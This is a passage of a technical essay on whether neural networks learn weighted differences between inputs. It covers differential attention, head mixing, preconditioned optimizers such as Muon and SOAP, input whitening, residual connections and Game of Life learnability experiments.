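The second map also doesn't seem to need as many heads as the first. In *Grouped Differential Attention* (Motif Technologies, 2025), several first maps share one second map. With 48 heads and 0.9 billion parameters, a ratio of 3 to 1 raised benchmark scores by 0.88% on average compared with 1 to 1, and a ratio of 11 to 1 lowered them by 2.01%. Ratios of 2 to 1 and 5 to 1 lowered them by less than 0.3%, so the gain at 3 to 1 may be noise. These tests compared only differential models with each other, but they suggest a less restrictive solution for an ordinary model to learn. If three maps share one subtracted map and the same values, four ordinary heads can reproduce them. The fourth head's output block then has to be −λ times the sum of the other three, but no two blocks have to be opposites.

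### Two tests that leave the representable functions unchanged

The clearest way to separate what a network can represent from what it learns is to add something that can't change which functions it can compute. Two studies did this with attention, though neither describes its experiment this way.

Kong and colleagues developed a method called DEX for adding a subtraction to models that are already trained. It changes a head's output O to

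O − λOW_D,

where W_D is a new trainable matrix. The next step multiplies this by the head's output block W, which gives O(I − λW_D)W. That is just O times a different output block, so an ordinary model could represent the result without DEX. Any advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data must come from training.

DEX was compared with other methods on several models, using the same 887 million tokens of text. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the benchmark averages appear to show a clear advantage for DEX. The last column leaves out one of the 11 tests, WSC, which asks which noun a pronoun refers to.

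| Method | Average of 11 tests | WSC | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.2% | 37.5% | 62.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5% | 40.4% | 63.6% |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 61.8% | 36.5% | 64.4% |
| DEX | 64.2% | 63.5% | 64.3% |

One model may have always answered yes on WSC and the other always no. Their scores of 36.5% and 63.5% add up to exactly 100%, as they would in that case, and several other models in the study also scored exactly 36.5%. This would explain the WSC result more simply than Kong and colleagues do, who attribute it to a better ability to rule out wrong nouns. Without WSC, DEX is no better than LoRA.

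DEX was somewhat better at learning from examples in the prompt, beating the best alternative by 0.4 to 2.2 points on three datasets. It also retrieved facts from long texts with 78.3% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for the original model, but the original model hadn't trained on the additional text. The evidence that this subtraction changes what the model learns is therefore limited.

DEX gives some evidence that training may not find a subtraction by itself. When λ started at zero, it stayed there, and DEX had no effect. This makes sense because the gradient for W_D is proportional to λ, so W_D can't learn while λ is zero. Kong and colleagues had to raise λ on a fixed schedule before letting training control it.

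The other study concerns explicit mixing of heads. An earlier design, talking-heads attention, uses a small table of learned numbers to combine the maps of different heads, both before and after the softmax. After the softmax, head i uses the map

Tᵢ₁A₁ + Tᵢ₂A₂ + … .

If the first two numbers are 1 and −λ and the rest are zero, this is differential attention without normalization. Talking-heads attention can therefore learn the subtraction but doesn't have it built in.

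*Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of attention that mixes the keys and values of different heads instead of their attention maps. Keys and values are linear functions of the tokens, so one different value matrix could produce the same mixture of several heads' values. As with DEX, the mixing adds no new functions. The trained models had about a billion parameters and saw 500 billion tokens in training.

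Without normalization, the loss was nearly identical to that of an ordinary Transformer. With normalization of each head, the mixing model had the lowest loss of the models they compared. These are the average scores on six benchmarks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.88% |
| Ordinary with normalization | 45.67% |
| Differential version 1 | 46.36% |
| Mixed keys and values with normalization | 46.39% |

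The second and fourth models can represent the same functions, yet the fourth scored 0.7 points higher and trained stably at a learning rate three times as high. So an extra linear step can change what an attention layer learns without changing what it can represent. This comparison is better evidence for an effect of training than any result for differential attention itself, although the extra step here mixes freely and isn't required to subtract.

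Peng and colleagues give a mathematical reason why mixing doesn't help without normalization. Call the table of mixing numbers M and the stacked weights of the separate heads C, so that the effective weights are MC. One training step changes them by

ΔM C + M ΔC + ΔM ΔC.

The last term is negligible for small steps. They conclude that the rest is an ordinary weight update, so the model tends to fall back to standard attention.

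The conclusion doesn't follow, because the remaining update generally differs from the one that an ordinary layer would make. If H is the slope of the loss for the effective weights, gradient descent changes an ordinary layer's weights by −ηH and the product by

−η(HCᵀC + MMᵀH).

Suppose M mixes two heads and has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1). The factor MMᵀ then multiplies the part of the gradient that is opposite in the two heads by 3.24, and the part they share by 0.04. Through this term, training adjusts the difference between the heads 81 times as fast as their sum. If M starts close to the identity matrix, MMᵀ barely changes the gradient, which might be why the mixing had so little effect.

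The argument also doesn't depend on what happens after the two matrices are multiplied. If it were correct, mixing would therefore be just as useless with normalization, but the results above contradict that.

The experiment without normalization isn't a direct test of version 1 either. Version 1's wide values require one map to combine with the values of several heads. Mixing the maps allows this, but mixing the values leaves each map with a single value matrix of ordinary width. The original paper tests version 1 without normalization directly. Peng and colleagues describe that variant as performing nearly identically to standard attention, but its loss was 3.122, compared with 3.087 for the ordinary model.

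### A case in which SGD does combine two heads

Ordinary heads can learn to work together when the task requires it. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, study a task in which each data point belongs to one of two clusters, and the model has to remove noise from it. The best estimate moves the noisy point z toward the centres of the clusters, weighted by how likely the point is to belong to each. In their simulation, the centres are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the variance within each cluster is 1 and the noise has variance 4. The best estimate is then

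0.2z + 0.8 × (the weighted average of the two centres).

A single head generally cannot do this subtraction, because the same value matrix determines both terms and would have to multiply one by 0.2 and the other by 0.8. It has been proved that one head is enough only if the noise and the clusters have equal variance, and that two heads are always enough. Two heads trained with SGD came close to the best possible error, but this is a numerical result in two dimensions, without a proof that training succeeds.

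The described solution adds the outputs of the two heads. One head keeps the first centre and removes the second, and the other does the reverse. In one such solution for the simulated clusters, one head's value matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 0.8 and the second by 0, and the other head's matrix swaps these factors, so no negative weights are needed. The experiment shows that SGD can find a useful way to divide work between ordinary heads, but it doesn't test whether SGD can learn a subtraction.

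A second construction in the same paper does contain one. Here the model has to handle clusters whose centres change from one prompt to the next, and each head adds its input to its output. The first head returns a combination of z and the weighted average of the centres, and the second simply copies z. The final linear layer outputs the first minus λ times the second, with

λ = 2 × noise variance / (cluster variance + noise variance),

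or 1.6 for the variances above. Gabet and colleagues prove that these weights give the best estimate for every prompt, and leave the question of how training discovers such solutions to future work. The task would suit a small-scale test of the first assumption, since the required subtraction is known exactly and an ordinary output layer can represent it.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

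A difference can be more sensitive than either of its parts. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, studied this with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause a wrong answer. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of the two maps' gradients with respect to the input, and θ the angle between them. The squared size of the difference's gradient is

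s₁² + λ²s₂² − 2λs₁s₂ cos θ.

With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal size, the difference between the two maps is 0.2 times as sensitive as one map if the gradients point in the same direction, and 1.8 times as sensitive if they point in opposite ones. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favors opposite directions, because the subtraction is most useful when one map rises where the other falls.

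They tested image models, some trained from scratch and some pretrained on images with captions. Attacks generally succeeded more often on the differential versions than on the ordinary ones, or about as often. The gap was largest on datasets with few classes and narrowed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gradients in opposite directions were also common in the differential models.

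An ordinary model that had learned the same subtraction through its output projection would be just as sensitive, since it would compute the same function. The higher success rate of attacks therefore suggests that ordinary attention had learned something else, at least in these image models. This result doesn't show whether training failed to find the subtraction or the models lacked the heads to represent it.

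Stacking more differential layers reduced the effect of small attacks, but the protection faded for larger ones. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the protection to repeated cancellation, in which each layer removes part of the disturbance its two maps share. They also give a formula for the depth at which differential attention becomes more robust than ordinary attention. The formula compares upper limits on the disturbance, and actual disturbances can be well below those limits, so it can't predict that depth in a real model.

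## What makes the combination easier to learn, and at what cost?

Mou and colleagues improved their sentence-pair network by giving it a − b as an extra input, although it could already compute that difference from a and b. The extra input doesn't let the network represent any new functions. It changes training because gradient descent adjusts weights, and each step changes a combination's contribution more when more inputs, or larger ones, can supply it. Other remedies rescale the gradient, start training near the right solution, or penalize weights that are far from it. Each has a drawback, and most can do harm if the difference is useless.

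### An extra input that adds no new function

Take a single linear layer with inputs a and b, and add a third input k(a − b) with weight w₃. The output is

(w₁ + kw₃)a + (w₂ − kw₃)b,

so the total weights on a and b are u₁ = w₁ + kw₃ and u₂ = w₂ − kw₃. Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes of the loss for these totals. The slope for w₃ is then k(g₁ − g₂), and one gradient step changes

u₁ by −η[g₁ + k²(g₁ − g₂)]

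u₂ by −η[g₂ − k²(g₁ − g₂)].

Adding the two lines shows that the sum of the weights changes by −η(g₁ + g₂), as it would without the third input. Subtracting them shows that the difference of the weights changes by −η(1 + 2k²)(g₁ − g₂), so the third input makes the difference learn 1 + 2k² times as fast.

With a correlation of 0.99, the learning speeds without the extra input are the two eigenvalues from before, 1.99 and 0.01. The number of steps below again uses the step size that learns the sum in one step.

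| Extra input | Speed of the sum | Speed of the difference | Steps to learn the difference to within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.99 | 0.01 | 914 |
| a − b | 1.99 | 0.03 | 303 |
| 7.07(a − b) | 1.99 | 1.01 | 7 |

Multiplying the extra input by 7.07 gives it a variance of 1. Without this rescaling, the gain is only threefold, so most of the improvement comes from the rescaling. With it, the condition number is (1 + ρ)/(2 − ρ), which stays below 2 however similar a and b are. Similarly, in the first version of differential attention, subtraction lowered the loss only when combined with normalization, though possibly for other reasons.

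The extra input also reduces the damage from weight decay. To output a − b, the layer now needs a weight of only about 0.14 on the third input and weights near zero on the other two. A weight decay of 0.01 now removes 1% of the difference, compared with half of it before the input was added.

The designer can add the difference a − b as an input without knowing λ. For example, a − 0.5b equals 0.25(a + b) + 0.75(a − b), and with the added input the layer can learn both parts quickly. However, the designer needs to know which inputs to pair. For two vectors whose entries correspond, adding the differences gives the layer 50% more weights. For 1,000 inputs in no particular order, there are 499,500 possible pairs.

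If the difference is only measurement noise, the layer now fits it as quickly as it fits the signal. With label noise of variance σ² and n examples, fitting one useless direction adds about σ²/n to the error on new data. That is negligible for one extra input and many examples, but not for thousands of extra inputs.

### Whitening the inputs

Whitening replaces the inputs with uncorrelated ones that all have variance 1. For a and b with a correlation of 0.99, the new inputs are 0.501(a + b) and 7.07(a − b). The condition number is then 1, so gradient descent on the full data learns any weighted difference in one step.

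This can ruin performance on new data, as Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) showed in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. Their argument applies to any rotation-invariant network with a dense first layer. A gradient step on one training example changes the first layer's output on another example in proportion to the inner product of the two input vectors. So what the network learns about its inputs depends only on the inner products between examples.

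If there are no more examples than inputs, whitening makes all the examples perpendicular to each other and equally long, so the table is the same for every dataset. When the designer whitens training and test examples together, the network's predictions on the test examples contain no information about the correct answers. When the designer computes the transformation from the training examples alone, the network can still interpolate between them, but it generalizes much worse than it could have.

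Whitening does less damage when there are more training examples. Wadia and colleagues give formulas for how many numbers are enough to describe everything in the training inputs that can affect the network's predictions. For 1,000 inputs and 2,000 examples, whitening reduces this count from 1.5 million to at most 1 million. With 100,000 examples, it reduces the count by only about 0.5%.

Even then, whitening changes which part of the solution the network learns first. If the low-variance directions are mostly noise, ordinary gradient descent with early stopping ends before fitting them, while a network with whitened inputs fits them from the start. Wadia and colleagues found that a partial, carefully tuned correction for curvature could speed up training and sometimes improve results on new data.

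### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Inside a deep network, the inputs to each layer change whenever earlier layers change, so whitening them once isn't enough. Matrix preconditioners instead transform each layer's gradient. For a dense layer, the gradient is a matrix G with one row per output and one column per input. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an NVIDIA report (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), presents the three main methods together.

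Shampoo keeps running averages of two matrices: L, the average of GGᵀ, which records how the gradients of different outputs vary together, and R, the average of GᵀG, which does the same for inputs. Its update is

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

SOAP uses the same two matrices only to choose the axes in which Adam runs. It rotates the gradient so that its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam, and rotates the result back. For the two similar inputs, the rotated axes are the sum and the difference, so Adam can give each its own step size.

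Muon stores neither matrix. It averages recent gradients into one matrix, which can be written as USVᵀ (a rotation, a scaling along each main direction and another rotation). Muon drops the scaling S, so its update is UVᵀ. It approximates UVᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications instead of computing the decomposition. If Shampoo used only the current gradient, its update would also be UVᵀ.

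Their effect on a − λb depends on how many outputs the layer has. Suppose it has one output and label noise dominates the gradients, whose variance along each direction is then proportional to the variance of the inputs. The methods give these ratios between the speed of the sum and the speed of the difference:

| Method | Speed of the sum relative to the difference |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 199 |
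| Adam, idealized | 199 |
| Muon | 199 |
| Shampoo | 53 |
| SOAP | 14 |
| Whitened inputs | 1 |

SOAP approximately whitens the gradient, which is weaker than whitening the inputs. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) defines the whitening matrix for a random gradient as the inverse square root of its covariance. Here, this matrix divides the speed of each direction by the square root of that direction's variance, so the speeds still differ by a factor of √199, or about 14. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2025) interprets Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as different approximations to this matrix.

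Muon does not help the layer learn the weighted difference here. A gradient with a single row has only one singular direction, so UVᵀ is the gradient rescaled to length 1.

Muon does help when different outputs use the sum and the difference, for example when one output has the target a + b and another has the target a − b. With all weights at zero, the downhill direction has rows (1.99, 1.99) and (0.01, −0.01). Muon turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so with steps of 0.01 both rows reach their correct weights after about 141 steps. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. In a linear model whose outputs line up with the main directions of the inputs, an idealized Muon learns all directions at the same rate, while gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. Both methods end at the same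 solution, so Muon's advantage there is temporary.

### Evidence from larger models

Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits whose color matched the digit 99% of the time. Color accounted for the directions with the most variance, and shape for weaker ones. With Muon, the network learned to classify digits of the wrong color sooner than with two optimizers that don't treat the weights as a matrix. Comparisons with Adam on other data were mixed. Small language models learned rare words faster with Muon, the two optimizers did about equally well at classifying hair color in photographs, and Adam did better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

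Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested which parts of a Transformer benefit from Muon. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some weight matrices and Adam for the rest.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| none | 3.924 |
| queries and keys | 3.893 |
| values | 3.830 |
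| output projection | 3.771 |
| values, output projection and feed-forward layers | 3.586 |
| all of these, plus queries and keys | 3.565 |

The output projection is the layer that would have to learn a subtraction between ordinary attention heads. Switching only this layer from Adam to Muon gave 43% of the total gain, so the layer seems to miss something useful when trained with Adam. The experiment doesn't show that it misses a subtraction. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to rare facts, which correspond to weak directions in the gradient, and found that models learned such facts better with Muon than with Adam.

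Comparisons like this one can exaggerate the benefit if Adam's settings are poor. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) doubled the speed of a widely used Adam baseline by changing only its learning rate. After tuning each optimizer separately, they found that AdamW (Adam with a modified weight decay) needed 1.4 times as much data as matrix methods to reach the same loss at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. Well-implemented matrix methods take up to 10% longer per step, which could cancel most of the remaining gain.

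The decline with size may not be inevitable. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that the advantage persists only if the settings are adjusted correctly for model size. Khona and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters and also found that Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, especially with very large batches. But they matched the size of the optimizers' updates instead of tuning each optimizer, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison may be unfair. Benchmark scores for Khona and colleagues' largest model were mixed. With Muon and twice the batch size, the coding average rose from 59.0% to 63.5%, but the mathematics average fell from 84.0% to 80.8%. In a much smaller reproduction, Lu and colleagues found no significant advantage for SOAP in final loss.

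SOAP uses more memory than Adam or Muon. For a square weight matrix, it stores six numbers per weight, while Adam stores two and Muon one. SOAP can also become unstable if it reuses old axes to save computation. In one of Khona and colleagues' runs, a model with 8 billion parameters diverged because SOAP's axes lagged behind the gradients. Recomputing the axes at every step and including the current gradient fixed the problem.

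Learning all directions equally fast can also keep a network from learning a rule that its training examples share. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through one shared layer. The task was the same for all 49 input-output pairs, but training covered only 14 of them. The network trained with SGD learned the common rule and applied it to the other 35 pairs. The network trained with idealized Muon fit the 14 pairs perfectly but failed on the rest, because it had memorized each pair separately.

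In a second experiment, each handwritten digit had an extra pixel whose position revealed its label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on it less than Muon did, because SGD first learned the digit's shape, which was the stronger feature. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. Speeding up the learning of a weak direction such as a − b is therefore worthwhile if it carries the signal, but not if it is a shortcut or noise.

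### Residual connections

Residual connections are the best-known case of building in something that layers could already represent. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain image networks with 20 and 56 layers. The deeper network had a higher error even on its training data. It could have represented the same function as the shallower one by copying those 20 layers and having the other 36 pass their inputs on unchanged, but training didn't find that solution.

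"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" added a block's input x to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x) and only F has trainable weights. The block now passes its input on unchanged when F = 0, and small random weights already make F close to zero. With these connections, deeper networks had lower errors than shallower ones.

A chain of single weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by w, every w starts at 0.5, and the output should equal the input. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 20 layers and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 56. If each layer multiplies by 1 + w instead, with w starting at zero, the output is correct before any training. Shrinking gradients can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues' plain networks already used normalization, which keeps signals from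 shrinking in this way.

A later explanation is that residual connections let a network learn in stages. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, study targets of the form

F(x) + αG(F(x)),

where F is simple, G is complicated and α is small. They prove that SGD can train a three-layer residual network to learn F in the lower layer and pass it on, so that the upper layer only has to learn G. If F consists of two weighted sums of d inputs and G is a polynomial of degree 10, a number of examples roughly proportional to d is enough for an error of order α². Earlier guarantees, for methods that learn everything at once, needed about d¹⁰. The proof compares residual networks with those methods and not with plain dense networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the connection. In the experiments, however, plain three-layer networks also failed to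 learn the G part from the same number of examples.

Allen-Zhu and Li also constructed a two-layer network with small weights by hand for certain polynomials of six inputs out of 40. With 5,000 examples, SGD found no solution with comparably small weights, even after an exhaustive search over network sizes, learning rates and weight decay.

A designer can treat a weighted difference in the same way, by adding a fixed a − b to the output of a trainable dense layer. The model can still represent every function the dense layer could represent alone, because the layer can cancel the fixed part. But if the built-in difference is wrong, cancelling it can be slow. Suppose the target is a + b and the correlation between a and b is 0.99. A layer that starts at zero learns the target in one step, because its error lies entirely in the sum. A layer that starts at a − b takes 914 steps to remove the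 difference. Meanwhile the loss is only 0.01, so the mistake is hard to notice until a and b become less correlated.

### Penalties that favor paired weights

A penalty can encourage opposite weights without fixing them. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight toward zero. Kopparti and Weyde (2020), in *Weight Priors for Learning Identity Relations*, replaced zero with a chosen matrix D, so the penalty is

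strength × the sum of (weight − D)²

over all first-layer weights. For each pair of inputs, D contains one hidden unit with weights 1 and −1 and another with −1 and 1, the same two units that compute |a − b|.

The penalty raised test accuracy from 50–55% to 100% on the earlier task of deciding whether two binary vectors are equal, for vectors of 3, 10 and 30 bits. As in the earlier experiments, the standard network's low score probably makes the task look harder than it is. But the result does show that a penalty can work as well as units with fixed weights.

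Penalty strengths of 3 or more reliably gave perfect accuracy. At a strength of 1, Adam still reached 100%, but SGD reached only 96% to 98%. At 30, the network began to do worse on an unrelated task it was learning at the same time.

A penalty that favors the wrong weights causes an error that remains however long training continues, whereas the effect of a wrong starting point eventually fades. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.99, suppose the target is a + b but the penalty is ½ × 0.01 × [(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ + 1)²], which favors a − b. The minimum is then at weights of about 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1.

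### More width or more time

The easiest remedy to try is a larger network or a longer run, since neither requires knowing anything about the solution. Springer and Kenyon (2020) tested the effect of size in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are alive. A cell with two living neighbors keeps its current state, a cell with three will be alive, and any other cell will be dead.

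A convolutional ReLU network with 25 weights can compute this rule exactly, and Springer and Kenyon wrote down a set that works. They then trained 64 such networks from random starts, with a million examples each, and only about 4.7% learned the rule. More than half learned it when each layer had three times as many filters, but predicting three or more steps ahead remained unreliable even at 24 times the minimal width.

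The signs of the weights were particularly important. Springer and Kenyon took starting weights from successful runs, flipped the sign of one randomly chosen weight and trained again. About 20% of these runs failed. When they flipped one sign in a finished solution and resumed training, about 90% failed to recover. Extra width probably helps because, as with |a − b|, some of the added units start with suitable signs.

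Changing the activation function can also make success likely, without adding width. Ahmed and Davis (2026) did this with the minimal network in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*.

| Activation function | Trainable parameters | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Square | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| ReLU with a trained slope for negative inputs | 28 | 124 of 128 |
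| Trained quadratic polynomial | 34 | 128 of 128 |

Squaring adds no parameters, so the improvement can't come from a larger network. The Life rule is true for a middle range of neighbor counts and false on both sides. A parabola already has this shape, whereas a ReLU network must build it from several units with opposite signs. An activation function chosen for one rule may suit another task less well.

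If training is just slow, running it longer is enough, though the loss can look flat for long periods. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes how networks that start with small weights can pass through several plateaus like the one in two-layer linear networks.

In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) describe a network that almost always learned the tasks it could represent. The network had to compute expressions such as 2a + 3b modulo 97. It received a and b as points on a circle, and its activation function raised each hidden unit's input to a fixed power. This restricts the network to a small family of functions that doesn't grow with width, so the tasks it can represent are known in advance. Training succeeded in 74 of the 75 runs on representable tasks and in none of the 510 runs on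 other tasks. The one failed run succeeded when it was trained for longer with a limit on the size of the gradients.

These results don't mean that a network generally learns what it can represent. The family is so small that any function in it that fits the training examples is almost certainly right everywhere, which leaves little room for shortcuts or memorization. This setup also can't represent plain subtraction, a − b modulo 97, for any power the researchers tried. Their theory implies that subtraction becomes representable if the network can train its own encoding of a and b, but the tasks they tested didn't include it.

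In a more ordinary ReLU network, Kam and colleagues varied the width of a narrow layer and trained on modular addition. With a width of 1 or 2, the network couldn't fit its training data. With 4 or 8, it memorized the data but didn't generalize within 50,000 steps. With 16, it generalized about 15,000 steps after fitting the training data, and with 128, about 5,000 steps after. Up to a point, extra width can therefore replace extra training steps. But a wider network takes more computation per step, because doubling the width of two neighboring dense layers quadruples the number of weights between them.

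### Finding the cause of a failure

These remedies address different problems, so it helps to find the cause before choosing a remedy. If a layer that should compute a weighted difference performs badly, four tests distinguish the main possible causes. Each test needs several random starts.

1. Solve by least squares. Freeze the earlier layers, record a and b on the training examples, and calculate the best linear weights for the desired output directly. If even these fit badly, the layer can't represent the target from its inputs, perhaps because λ varies or rounding has erased the difference. If they fit much better than the trained weights, the problem is optimization or weight decay. If both fit well but fail on new data, the problem is the data.

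2. Start from the known solution. Set the weights to 1 and −λ and resume training with the same settings. If the loss is lower than in the original run and stays there, training had failed to find the solution. If the weights shrink steadily, weight decay is probably too strong, and if they fluctuate, the step size is too large. If the loss is no lower than before, the network already had another solution that fits equally well, such as a shortcut. Springer and Kenyon cite earlier work by Nye and colleagues in which minimal networks for parity and for the fast Fourier transform succeeded only when they started close to a solution.

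3. Whiten the inputs, or add the difference rescaled to variance 1, and train again from random weights. If the layer now approaches the least-squares loss in far fewer steps, a slow direction was the cause. If the training loss falls faster but the error on new data rises, the difference is mostly noise, and stopping early or leaving the inputs alone is better.

4. Add data. If the error on new examples falls steadily as the training set grows, the layer had too few examples. If it doesn't, add examples in which a and b differ more or the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Springer and Kenyon's minimal networks succeeded far more often when the training grids had a particular share of living cells, and *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a single well-chosen grid can be enough to learn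 the Game of Life.
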